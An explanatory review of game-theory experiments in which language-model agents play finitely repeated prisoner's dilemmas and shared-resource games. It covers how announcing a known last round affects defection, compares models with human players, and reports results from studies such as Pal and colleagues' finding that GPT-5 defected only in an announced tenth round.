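# Language-model agents facing a known last round or a shared resource that can run out

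## The game theory behind final rounds and shared stocks

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists have tested it for decades by paying volunteers to play simple games in a laboratory, and researchers now run many of the same games with language-model agents, programs in which a large language model picks the moves. In one kind of experiment, a pair of agents plays the same game a stated number of times. Each agent can respond to the other's move in the next round, but neither can respond to a move made in the final round. In another kind, several agents harvest from a common-pool resource, a shared stock, such as the fish in a lake, in which whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others. The stock regrows between harvests only if the users leave enough of it.

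An agent that betrays its partner in the last round, or a group that empties the lake in the last season, may have planned badly, or it may have planned well for a future that ends where the experimenter said it would. More skill at planning should fix bad planning, but it would not help an agent whose plans stop too early, and might even make that agent more thorough. Both kinds of experiment therefore raise the question of which fault caused the harm they record.

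### Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, 1 instead of 0 against a defector), yet if both defect, each gets 2 points fewer than if both had cooperated. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, count overuse of commons and extraction of natural resources among the situations that centre on the same conflict.

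Repeating the game changes the calculation because a player can now answer one defection with another. The best-known policy of this sort is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Suppose the game has a known horizon, meaning that the experimenter tells the players exactly how many rounds it will last, in this case ten. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns 10 × 3 = 30 points. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 27 + 5 = 32, because there is no eleventh round in which the opponent can retaliate. Defecting in rounds 9 and 10 earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30, because the opponent answers the first defection in round 10, which cancels the extra gain. Defecting from the start earns only 14.

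The best plan against tit-for-tat, then, is to cooperate until the last round and defect there, which is called last-round defection. But an opponent who has worked this out will not play tit-for-tat in round 10. The table gives the points for five plans against three opponents: one who plays tit-for-tat in all ten rounds, one who defects regardless in round 10, and one who does so from round 9.

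| Plan | Tit-for-tat throughout | Tit-for-tat, but defects in round 10 | Tit-for-tat, but defects in rounds 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Defect only in round 10 | **32** | 28 | 25 |
| Defect from round 9 | 30 | **30** | 26 |
| Defect from round 8 | 28 | 28 | **28** |
| Always defect | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Each time the opponent plans to defect one round earlier, the best reply, in bold, also moves one round earlier. If both players keep adjusting to each other in this way, defection spreads from the last round to earlier ones until no cooperation is left, and each player ends up with 10 points instead of 30. This process is called unravelling.

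Backward induction means working out the best move in the last round first, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) set out the argument in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In the final round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. In the round before, their choices cannot affect what happens in the final round, so only the present payoff matters and both defect again. The same step applies to every earlier round, so both players defect throughout a game of any finite length.

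This argument is stronger for the last round than for earlier ones. Defecting in the last round earns more whatever the opponent does, but defecting earlier earns more only if the player expects the opponent to defect too, or never to retaliate. Against an opponent who never retaliates, defecting in all ten rounds earns 50. If the opponent cooperates in round 9 and will return cooperation in round 10 with probability *p*, cooperating in round 9 and defecting in round 10 earns 3 + 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 4 + 4*p*. Defecting in both rounds earns 5 + 1 = 6, so waiting until round 10 to defect is better when *p* is greater than one half.

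Cooperating in the first round takes far less trust than that. Embrey and colleagues measure the trust needed by comparing two strategies: always defecting, and "grim trigger", which cooperates until either player defects and then defects for good. With the payoffs used here and ten rounds, grim trigger does better on average than always defecting if a player thinks there is more than a 1 in 17 chance that the opponent is also playing grim trigger. Defecting from round 1 is the textbook solution, but in this comparison it makes sense only if the player is almost certain that the opponent will do the same, so how early an agent defects is not a good measure of how well it reasons.

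### Reputation, and endings nobody can date

Backward induction requires that both players be rational, that each know the other is rational, that each know the other knows this, and so on without end. Kreps and colleagues studied what happens when this knowledge is slightly incomplete, and their answer has become the standard account of how self-interested players can cooperate in a game with a known end.

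In their model, one player thinks there is a slight chance that the opponent can play only tit-for-tat. The opponent is in fact an ordinary self-interested player. If the opponent defects where tit-for-tat would have cooperated, both sides know they face a rational player, backward induction applies from there on, and both defect until the end. An early defection gives the opponent one good round but sacrifices cooperation in all the later ones. With many rounds left, the opponent does better by continuing to imitate tit-for-tat, and the first player does better by cooperating, even while strongly suspecting the imitation. The remaining rounds become too few to be worth protecting only near the end.

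Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the size of the slight chance but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, their proof guarantees that the opponent keeps playing tit-for-tat while more than 2 + 6/*q* rounds remain, where *q* is the chance the first player assigns. If *q* is 10%, that is 62 rounds, so the guarantee never applies in a ten-round game. They say that their bounds are loose, and cooperation can survive in much shorter games, but the proof alone does not establish how much cooperation to expect in ten rounds.

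Cooperation also becomes possible when the number of rounds is not common knowledge among the players. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper, shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge is enough.

Experimenters can also avoid a known last round by ending the game at random. They tell players the continuation probability δ, the chance that another round follows, and make a random draw after each round. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (2002) used this rule to imitate an endless game in the laboratory, with fixed-length games as controls. Against a grim-trigger opponent, cooperating throughout earns an expected 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). Defecting from the start earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later one, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). The two are equal at δ = 0.5, and cooperation earns more above that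 value.

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) use different payoffs that happen to give the same critical value. They point out that a player who is right to cooperate in round 1 is also right to cooperate in round 20, because the chance of a further round never changes. With a known length and the same opponent, the best plan is to cooperate until the last round and defect there. Changing only how the game ends therefore changes what a good planner should do, which makes the ending useful to vary in a test.

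### A stock that regrows

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs on offer in round 10 are the same whatever the players did in round 9, so earlier moves affect later ones only through what the players remember. When players draw on a shared stock, overuse in one round also leaves less for later rounds.

In a simple example, five users share a stock of 100 units for twelve rounds. After each harvest, the remaining stock doubles, up to a ceiling of 100. If the users take a total of 50 units in a round, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, but if they take 51, the remaining 49 grow back only to 98. The sustainable threshold, the largest total harvest after which the stock regrows to its present level, is therefore 50. Harvesting 50 units in each of the twelve rounds yields 600 units, or 120 for each user.

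The group can do better by taking 50 units in each of the first eleven rounds and all 100 in the last, for a total of 550 + 100 = 650. No plan beats this, because the harvest can come only from the initial 100 units and from regrowth, which is at most 50 units in each of the eleven intervals before the last harvest. Taking the whole stock in the last round, because no later round gives it value to the players, is a final-period harvest. Even five users who trusted each other completely and shared every unit equally would do it if they cared only about the twelve rounds.

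The shared stock and the prisoner's dilemma have different endgames. If two prisoner's dilemma players could sign a binding contract, they would rule out last-round defection, since their combined payoff is higher when both cooperate (3 + 3) than when one defects (5 + 0). Five users sharing a stock would include the final-period harvest in such a contract.

Emptying the stock in the last round harms whoever comes later. If the group had left 50 units, the stock would have grown back to 100, and a new group could have taken 650 over another twelve rounds. The first group's extra 50 units therefore deprive the next group of 650. In a simulation that ends after the last round, there is no next group, so emptying the stock hurts nobody. It is evidence about harm only to the extent that the same agent would do the same thing if real successors were waiting.

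Collapse in the first rounds, by contrast, greatly reduces the harvest of the users who cause it. If they take all 100 units in round 1, they get 100 in total instead of 650. If they take 50 and then the whole stock in round 2, they get 150. Smaller overuse can also exhaust the stock. A group that takes 60 a round finds 80 units in round 2 and only 40 in round 3. It takes all 40, which brings its total to 160 and leaves nothing for the remaining nine rounds.

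Horizon-driven harm is harm to others that a competent agent causes because its plan gives no weight to what happens after a certain point. Weak planning is an agent's failure to work out or act on the consequences of its moves, including those that hurt the agent itself. A shared stock that is left untouched until round 12 and then vanishes suggests a short horizon, while one that vanishes in round 2 suggests weak planning.

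An early collapse only suggests that the users failed to see it coming, because a shared stock also contains a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose five users have agreed to take 10 units each in round 11 and split the full stock equally in round 12, for 20 each. If one of them takes 20 in round 11 instead, the remaining 40 units grow to 80, and everyone's last share falls to 16. That user finishes with 36 units instead of 30, the other four finish with 26 each, and the group loses 10 units overall. Anyone who expects this has a reason to take more in round 10, so cooperation can unravel backward from the last round, as it does in a repeated game. An early collapse might therefore come from users who planned competently but expected the worst of each other, and purpose-built tests are needed to distinguish them from users who did not foresee the collapse.

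### What people do

Human players are the natural comparison, and they do not follow backward induction. In *Cooperation without Reputation*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996) had 30 students at the University of Iowa each play two ten-round games. In each of the first nine rounds, more than half of the choices were cooperative. In the tenth, players cooperated in 14 of 60 cases, about 23%. In a separate treatment, where players met each opponent only once, they cooperated 22% of the time after some practice. The last round of a repeated game is strategically the same as a single game, and these figures suggest that people treated it much like one.

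Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed the raw data from five earlier experiments, three of which used ten-round games. In those three, 14% to 22% of players cooperated in the last round of their first game. By the last game of the session, the last-round rate was 27% among the Iowa students, who played only two games, and 7% and 0% in the other two experiments, where players had more practice. Over the same period, cooperation in the first round rose in all three experiments, to between 67% and 93%.

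At first, many people switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. As they play more games, they settle on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which they cooperate up to some round (if the other side does) and defect from then on. This raises cooperation early in the game. Once they have settled on these strategies, they slowly start defecting in earlier rounds. In Embrey and colleagues' new experiment, each person played up to 30 games. In the eight-round version with the milder temptation to defect, first-round cooperation rose from 80% in the first fifteen games to 88% in the later ones, while last-round cooperation fell from 9% to 3%.

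Repeated play may not unravel cooperation completely. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mao, Dworkin and colleagues, 2017), 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. The first defection came earlier and earlier for several days, then stabilized after about a week. Around 40% of the players kept resisting the shift toward earlier defection, even when they earned much less by doing so.

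Studies disagree about whether reputation explains the cooperation. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Andreoni and Miller, varied the chance that a player's opponent was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and judged that the reputation model predicted play well. Cooper and colleagues looked at individual pairs and found only 3 of 30 that behaved as the model requires. In the version of the equilibrium they computed, cooperation drops below 10% by round 5, but actual cooperation stayed above 50% for four more rounds. Some people seem simply to like cooperating with a cooperator. Cooper and colleagues estimate from one-shot games that about one player in eight does.

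People also plan badly, in the sense defined above. Duffy and colleagues told their subjects that they faced a computer playing grim trigger, and explained what that meant. Once a subject has defected against such an opponent, cooperating again can only lose points. Even so, 52% of the students in the main laboratory group cooperated again at least once after defecting. Many also tried to guess when the random draw would end the game and defected in the round they thought would be the last, although each round they reached had the same chance of being the last.

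The classic measurement for groups larger than two is the public goods game, in which members decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot. In *Why Free Ride?*, Andreoni (1988) told groups of five people that they would play ten rounds and gave each person 50 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to its owner if kept, or half a cent to each of the five members if contributed, so each contributed token earned the group 2.5 cents but left the giver half a cent worse off. In groups whose membership stayed the same, the average contribution fell from 24.1 tokens in round 1 to 5.8 in round 10, when 70% of the members gave nothing.

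A decline like that, in people or in language models, does not by itself establish that the players were using backward induction from the last round. Andreoni's experiment is the best reason for caution. A parallel set of players changed groups after every round, so they had no lasting partners to build a reputation with. If strategy kept contributions up, these players should have given less than the fixed groups. They gave more, by at least a full token in all but one case, and they still gave 12.2 tokens in round 10. When Andreoni then announced an unexpected second series, the fixed groups immediately returned to roughly their round 1 contributions, so they had not been slowly learning that giving does not pay. He also notes that contributions decay in experiments where nobody knows the length of the game. However, people who have to plan the whole game do plan for its end. *Strategically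 Planned Behavior in Public Good Experiments* reports on people who had to write down a complete strategy in advance and could revise it between simulations. Most of their final strategies start with a full contribution, then match the average of what the others gave, and stop cooperating in the last period or periods regardless of what happened before.

### How a language model becomes a player

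Because a language model reads and writes text, the experimenter has to present the game as text and convert the reply into a move. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which compares 25 models on 38 games, shows a typical prompt for round 7 of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt contains the two options open to each player, the points for each combination, the total number of rounds, both players' moves in rounds 1 to 6, and a request for a choice. Affonso labels the options with randomly varied neutral letters instead of the words "cooperate" and "defect". In experiments of this type, a program then extracts the chosen option from each player's reply, adds up the points, adds the round to the record and sends the next prompt. In a resource game, the prompt also gives the size of the stock,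 and the reply contains a number of units.

The model in such a set-up usually has no memory beyond the record in the prompt. It can identify the last round only if the prompt announces it, or if the prompt states the total number of rounds and the model compares this with the rounds already listed. People defect earlier and earlier over dozens of games, but a model starts each game afresh unless the researcher pastes in the record of earlier ones. For a model with an empty record, people's first game is therefore a fairer baseline than their play after long practice. Affonso puts final-round cooperation among people at 10 to 20%, which is close to the 14 to 22% that Embrey and colleagues found in people's first ten-round game and well above the rate in most groups after long practice.

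## How agents are told when a game ends, and whether its length changes their play

An experimenter can tell a model the exact number of rounds, a minimum number, or the probability that the game continues after each round, or can leave the ending out of the prompt. The best move depends on what the model was told, so readers need to know what the prompt contained before they can call a move a mistake or a sign of a short planning horizon.

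The table compares the four cases for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, played against a grim-trigger opponent.

| What the prompt contains | Best reply to grim trigger | Where backward induction can start |
|---|---|---|
| An exact number, such as 10 rounds | Cooperate through round 9, defect in round 10 | Round 10 |
| A minimum, such as at least 10 rounds | Cooperate through round 9, then decide by guessing whether the game will go on | Nowhere, unless the players take the minimum for the end |
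| A continuation probability δ | Cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5, defect in every round if it is below | Nowhere |
| Nothing | Depends on the player's own guess about the length | Nowhere, unless the players share a belief about the longest possible game |

With a minimum of ten rounds, the choice is easy in the first nine because another round is sure to follow. In round 10 the player has to guess whether there will be an eleventh. If the chance of one is *p*, cooperating in round 10 and defecting in round 11 earns 3 + 5*p* on average over the two rounds, while defecting in round 10 earns 5 + *p*, so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. A player who takes "at least ten" to mean "ten" will defect in round 10, just as if the game were known to end there.

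If the prompt contains nothing about the game's end, theory allows more than one way to play. Two players can sensibly cooperate throughout if both expect a long game, or defect throughout if each expects the other to defect.

However, hiding the exact length does not always block backward induction. Suppose the length is random, but it is common knowledge that the game cannot go past round 15. If the players reach round 15, they will know it is the last, so they can reason backward from it to round 1 as they would in a game of fixed length.

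### A fifteen-round game with no announced end

In *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, exchanging messages before each move. According to the paper's first version, the game's length was random, but the players knew it could not exceed 15 rounds, and a known maximum implies defection in every round. The models kept up about 70% cooperation, and the researchers presented this as a departure from equilibrium similar to the one people show.

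They later checked the raw records and published a correction, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Every game had run for exactly 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number and not when the game would end, so a model in round 15 could not have known it was the last. Backward induction requires a known last round, so it made no prediction for the models to depart from, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the claim.

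The correction also revealed a fault that could mislead anyone studying endgames. Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers, returned an empty reply in 1,498 of 1,920 moves. The program recorded every empty reply as a defection, and the first version had credited this model with "strategic defection timing". As first recorded, cooperation across all models fell to 76% during the game. Without the empty replies, it was 94.5% in rounds 1 and 2, 89.4% in rounds 9 and 10, and 89.5% across rounds 11 to 15.

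These flat rates are to be expected from cooperative players who do not know when the game will end. They are not evidence of how the same models would behave if they knew. The same limit applies to other experiments that do not tell agents this, including a simulation in which agents share an energy reserve.

### The same expected length, with and without a known end

A game with continuation probability δ lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so an experimenter can match it with a fixed-length game of that many rounds. Dal Bó did this with people. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated his design with six models, the newest from early 2025. The prompt gave a continuation probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75 in the "dice" sessions and a length of 1, 2 or 4 rounds in the "finite" sessions. Half of the sessions ran the three treatments in reverse order to control for carryover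 between them.

Two cooperators earned 65 points each and two defectors 35 each, while a lone defector earned 100 and the other player 10. Under these payoffs, cooperating against grim trigger earns more than defecting if δ is above 35/65, or about 0.54. At δ = 0.5, cooperating earns slightly less than defecting (130 expected points against 135), and at δ = 0.75 it earns much more (260 against 205). Players who respond to the incentive should therefore cooperate more at 0.75 than at 0.5.

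The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices that Zheng and colleagues report for Dal Bó's human players and for the models.

| Players | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| Six models pooled | 16.2 | 21.4 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 37.5 | 46.9 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 36.6 |
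| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 21.1 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 37.5 | 25.0 | 30.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 65.9 |
| o1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

People cooperated more as δ rose. They also cooperated more in the dice sessions than in finite games of the same expected length, except in the one-round game, which is the same in both formats. The models' pooled cooperation rate in the dice sessions did not rise between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75. Neither did the plain average of the six models, which was 41.2% at 0.5 and 36.6% at 0.75. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models respond to whether a game may continue but not to how likely it is to continue.

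The models differ more than the pooled row shows. A one-round game and a dice game with δ = 0 are the same game, since both always end after the first move, yet the pooled cooperation rate is 16% in the first and 33% in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about continuation prompts cooperation even where the stated probability is zero. If so, the effect is almost entirely confined to the two Claude models, since the other four average about 9% in both versions. The samples also look small. Every one-round rate is a multiple of 1/32, which would fit 32 decisions per model, so DeepSeek-V3's fall from 12.5% to 3.1% may be a difference of three choices.

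Claude 3.5 cooperated at least 98.7% of the time at all three continuation probabilities, including the one that ruled out a second round. This is a default response, a choice that stays nearly the same when the incentives change. o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason before answering, defaulted to defection and cooperated less than 10% of the time in all six conditions. That may be a sensible policy against partners who defect, but it gives no sign that the length of the game affected the choice. A model that defects by default would also defect in the last round of a ten-round game, so anyone who looked only at that round could mistake the default for planning around a known ending.

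GPT-4o's play in finite games looks more like a response to length, with cooperation rising from 22% to 47% as the games got longer. A player who cooperates in every round except the last would cooperate 0%, 50% and 75% of the time in games of one, two and four rounds. GPT-4o's averages could reflect a weaker version of that plan or a general tendency to cooperate more in longer games, and only rates for individual rounds would distinguish the two. In games with an expected length of four rounds, GPT-4o cooperated less when the end was uncertain than when it was known, the reverse of what people did.

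### From ten expected rounds to little more than one

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested a much wider range. They set the stopping probability at 10%, 25% or 75% per round, giving about 10, 4 and 1.3 expected rounds. With their payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent earns more than defecting at 10% and 25%. At 75%, cooperating earns an expected 4 points and defecting earns 5.3.

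Each of these tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies, such as tit-for-tat and a player that moves at random, and two copies each of one Google model and one OpenAI model. The tournament ran for five phases, and in each phase everyone played everyone else. Strategies that scored well per move received more copies in the next phase, and poor ones died out. The models were given the payoffs, the stopping probability and the earlier moves of the match, and were told to maximise their total score and write a short rationale before moving. Matches also stopped after 30 rounds, but Payne and Alloui-Cros do not mention this cap in their account of the prompt. At a stopping probability of 10%, only about one match in twenty would last that long.

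Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newer of the two Google models tested, cooperated in 85% of its moves when the game had a 10% chance of ending after each round, in 77% at a 25% chance, and in 2% at a 75% chance. Theory predicts the large drop between 25% and 75%, because cooperation can benefit a player in the first two games but not in the third. By the last phase at 75%, the number of Gemini players had grown from 2 to 16.

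OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time when the chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, 25% and 75%, and it died out by the third phase of the 75% tournament. The higher rate at 75% may reflect the length of the matches, which lasted 1.3 rounds on average and so consisted mostly of opening moves, made before any opponent could defect and provoke retaliation. Payne and Alloui-Cros suggest instead that the model became more trusting as the future shrank. Two of its responses, however, stayed much the same at all three settings. It cooperated again at least 99% of the time after a round of mutual cooperation, and 16% to 19% of the time after an opponent had exploited it. After exploiting an opponent, it did return to cooperation more often at 25% (56% of the time) than at 10% (33%), but no such case arose at 75%, so this shift cannot explain the high rate there.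 The model did react to its opponents, but its willingness to open with cooperation looks like another default response.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also studied the models' written rationales. They drew a random tenth of the nearly 32,000 and had two other language models label whether each one referred to the remaining rounds or the chance of stopping. The two labellers agreed on 84% of the sample, and the counts below use only those rationales. The counts at 10% and 25% appear to pool older and newer models from each company.

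| Stopping probability | Google models: rationales that mention the end | Cooperation with / without a mention | OpenAI models: rationales that mention the end | Cooperation with / without a mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% of 1,077 | 87% / 85% | 58% of 652 | 93% / 87% |
| 25% | 55% of 218 | 63% / 82% | 43% of 129 | 82% / 78% |
| 75% | 99% of 148 | 1% / 0% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 3 / 7 of 7 |

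At a 75% stopping probability, Gemini mentioned the end in 146 of 148 rationales and defected in 145 of those 146. Over the four kinds of tournament that Payne and Alloui-Cros break down, including one with a 10% stopping probability and a constant supply of random players, the OpenAI models mentioned the end in 558 rationales and cooperated in 508 of them. Cooperating is a reasonable response to the long expected match at 10%, but not to the short one at 75%. However, ten rationales are too few to establish how GPT-4o mini usually handled this. Elsewhere, Payne and Alloui-Cros report higher overall rates of mention (94% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI) than their breakdown gives (about 70% and 58%).

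Mentioning the stopping probability is weak evidence of planning, because the probability is in the prompt and a model can simply repeat it. In one rationale, with a stopping probability of 75%, GPT-4o mini cited the high chance of the game ending and then recommended cooperating to build trust for later rounds. In another tournament, where the probability was 10%, Claude 3 Haiku defected after describing it as high.

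The best evidence that the written reasoning affects play is a mistake by Gemini. In the one sampled case where it mentioned the game's end at a 75% stopping probability and still cooperated, it had calculated an expected length of four rounds, which is correct for a 25% stopping probability, and argued for cooperation on that basis. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the reasoning produces the move. The mistake fits that view, but it is a single case, and they ran each tournament only once. The cooperation rates establish a narrower point, that at least one 2025 model changed its play drastically when another round became unlikely.

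### Knowing the kind of game without counting the rounds

A model can respond to how a game ends without reasoning from the round it is in. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a public goods game to try to separate responding to the ending from reasoning about the current round. In each round, four agents received 20 tokens each and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each agent, so contributing one token left the giver 0.6 tokens worse off and the group as a whole 0.6 better off. The agents were Qwen 2.5 models, an open-weight family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Teo tested both base models, which only continue text, and versions trained further to follow instructions.

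One prompt specified 10 rounds. Another set no fixed end but an 80% chance of a further round each time, and a third mentioned only "a series of rounds". The 80% version has an expected length of five rounds, half that of the 10-round version, so a model that simply gave more in longer games should have given less in the 80% version.

An 80% chance of another round is more than enough to support cooperation. If all four agents contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens a round. An agent who keeps its 20 tokens while the others contribute earns 44 once, but if the others then stop contributing for good, it earns 20 in every later round. Contributing is better when the probability of another round is above (44 − 32)/(44 − 20), or one half.

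The 32B instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more under the indefinite horizon than under the finite one, depending on the temperature, which sets how random the model's output is. The smaller models and all the base models contributed about the same under both. Teo then added a sentence to the ten-round prompt announcing that this was the final round. The 32B model still contributed its usual amount at every temperature but one, and he treats the exception as noise because it did not replicate. In his main experiment, average contributions at every model size stayed flat or rose slightly over the ten rounds, while average contributions in his human comparison group fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

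Teo explains this with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they do about other players. A level-0 player does not think strategically, a level-1 player plays the best response to level-0 players, and so on. He argues that the model recognises the type of game, recalls a level of play that its training tied to that type, and keeps to it. On this account, "no fixed end" prompts more cooperation than "10 rounds", but the model never works out what being in round 10 implies.

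The 32B model used some details of its prompt but not the announcement of the last round. When Teo told it how much the other three would contribute, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate when others do. Knowing that round 10 is the last would not lead an agent like this to cause harm in that round, because the end of the game does not affect its plan.

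Contributing in the last round is not necessarily a failure to reason, however. An agent that wants to match its partners' generosity would also give in round 10 if they had given in round 9, and it might give less in a finite game because it expected less from them. Teo limits his claim to the model's behaviour and leaves its internal computation open. The prompt he prints for the final-round test describes a ten-round task, lists the results of two rounds, and then announces the final round. If the agents saw it in that form, the announcement contradicted the rest of the prompt.

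The study is a single-author working draft that tested one older model family, and only the largest model responded to the horizon. Teo notes that showing size is the cause would require a comparison across families. He also notes that the more capable models in Affonso's benchmark defect in the last round of a finite game, and concludes that backward induction may appear only in models larger than those he tested.

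## The announced last round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

GPT-4 ignored an announced last round in 2023, as Teo's Qwen model did later. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. The prompt gave the total number of rounds and the current round number, and each model answered with a single token. In each round, both players earned 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing.

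In the 2025 journal version, which adds Claude 2 and Llama 2, Akata and colleagues report that GPT-4 never defected against a copy of itself or a program that always cooperated. It scored 80 points in those games and would have scored 82 by defecting in round 10. Against a program that defected once and then cooperated, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game.

GPT-4 did exploit a partner when the prompt made the opportunity plain. Akata and colleagues told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and it defected in every round, which earns the most against a partner who never retaliates. No partner can retaliate after round 10 either, but GPT-4 would have had to infer that from the round numbers, and it may have failed to do so.

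### Exactly ten rounds or at least ten

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, isolated the effect of announcing the last round. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model played one game against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 15 games. The prompt listed the moves and points from all earlier rounds, gave the current round number, and stated that the interaction would last 10 rounds. In a second set of 15 games, the prompt instead stated that the interaction would last at least 10 rounds.

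When the prompt included "at least", which left the last round unknown, every model cooperated in every round. Without those words, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games, while the other four models cooperated to the end. The two prompts were otherwise the same, so knowing which round was last very probably made GPT-5 defect. Each pairing played only once per treatment, but GPT-5 did the same in all six seats it filled.

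Against the other models, GPT-5 finished with 32 points and its partner with 27. Full cooperation would have given each of them 30. GPT-5 read the schedule correctly and acted on it, so weak planning does not explain its partner's 3-point loss.

Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models applied backward induction, since even GPT-5 cooperated in round 9. None did apply the full argument, which runs back to round 1, but this does not show that GPT-5 planned badly. Suppose GPT-5 had started to defect in round 9 and every partner had responded by defecting in round 10. It would have earned 30 points against each of the four cooperative models, 2 fewer than it got. Against a copy of itself that still waited until round 10 to defect, it would also have earned 30, 2 more than the 28 it got in self-play. Its total over the five games would have been 150 points instead of 156. GPT-5 could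 not know who its partners were, but waiting until the last round was the better policy against this group.

The other four models did give up points, since defecting in round 10 pays more whatever the partner does.

### Why four models cooperated in round 10

A model might cooperate in the last round because it prefers to, or because it does not notice that the round is the last. Pal and colleagues describe the models as informed that the current round was the final one, but the prompt only implied this. The total of 10 rounds appeared near the top and the current round number, 10, appeared after the whole record of play, so the model had to combine the two to work out that the round was the last.

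The ten-round prompts in the supplement ask for a single character and forbid any explanation, so GPT-5 could not write out its reasoning in its answer. Pal and colleagues ran it at high reasoning effort, which let it work through the problem privately first. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, but it cooperated in round 10, so private reasoning was apparently not enough to ensure defection in the last round. Because the prompts banned explanations, there is no visible reasoning that might show why Gemini cooperated.

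In a separate experiment, Pal and colleagues had each model play a one-shot version of the game 50 times, telling it there would be no further interaction. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 8 times, and Llama 3.3 cooperated all 50 times. A player that counts only its own points faces the same choice in round 10 of 10, yet Claude and GPT-4o always cooperated in that round.

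That difference may have arisen because both models overlooked that round 10 was the last, or because they were returning the cooperation their partner had shown for nine rounds, which they could not do in a one-shot game. A general preference for cooperation cannot explain it, and neither can an inability to see that defecting pays, because both models defected every time the prompt spelled out that nothing would follow. Llama's cooperation looks like a default response, since it cooperated even in the one-shot game.

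### One-sentence instructions and stopping probabilities

In most of their experiments, Pal and colleagues described a single situation to a model and asked for its next move, rather than having it play a whole game. They asked 50 times for each of five situations: the first round, and the round after each of the four possible outcomes. The game lasted "several rounds", with no stated end. They then repeated this nine times, each time adding one sentence to the prompt. The table gives the number of cooperative choices, out of 50, after a round in which both players had cooperated.

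| Added sentence, in substance | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Outscore your partner | 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit your partner to the full | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximise your own points | 50 | 50 | 0 | 12 | 15 |
| Keep winning in mind | 50 | 50 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Any of the other five: play like a professional, be saintly, aim for fairness, collect points without exploiting, or consider your partner's welfare | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

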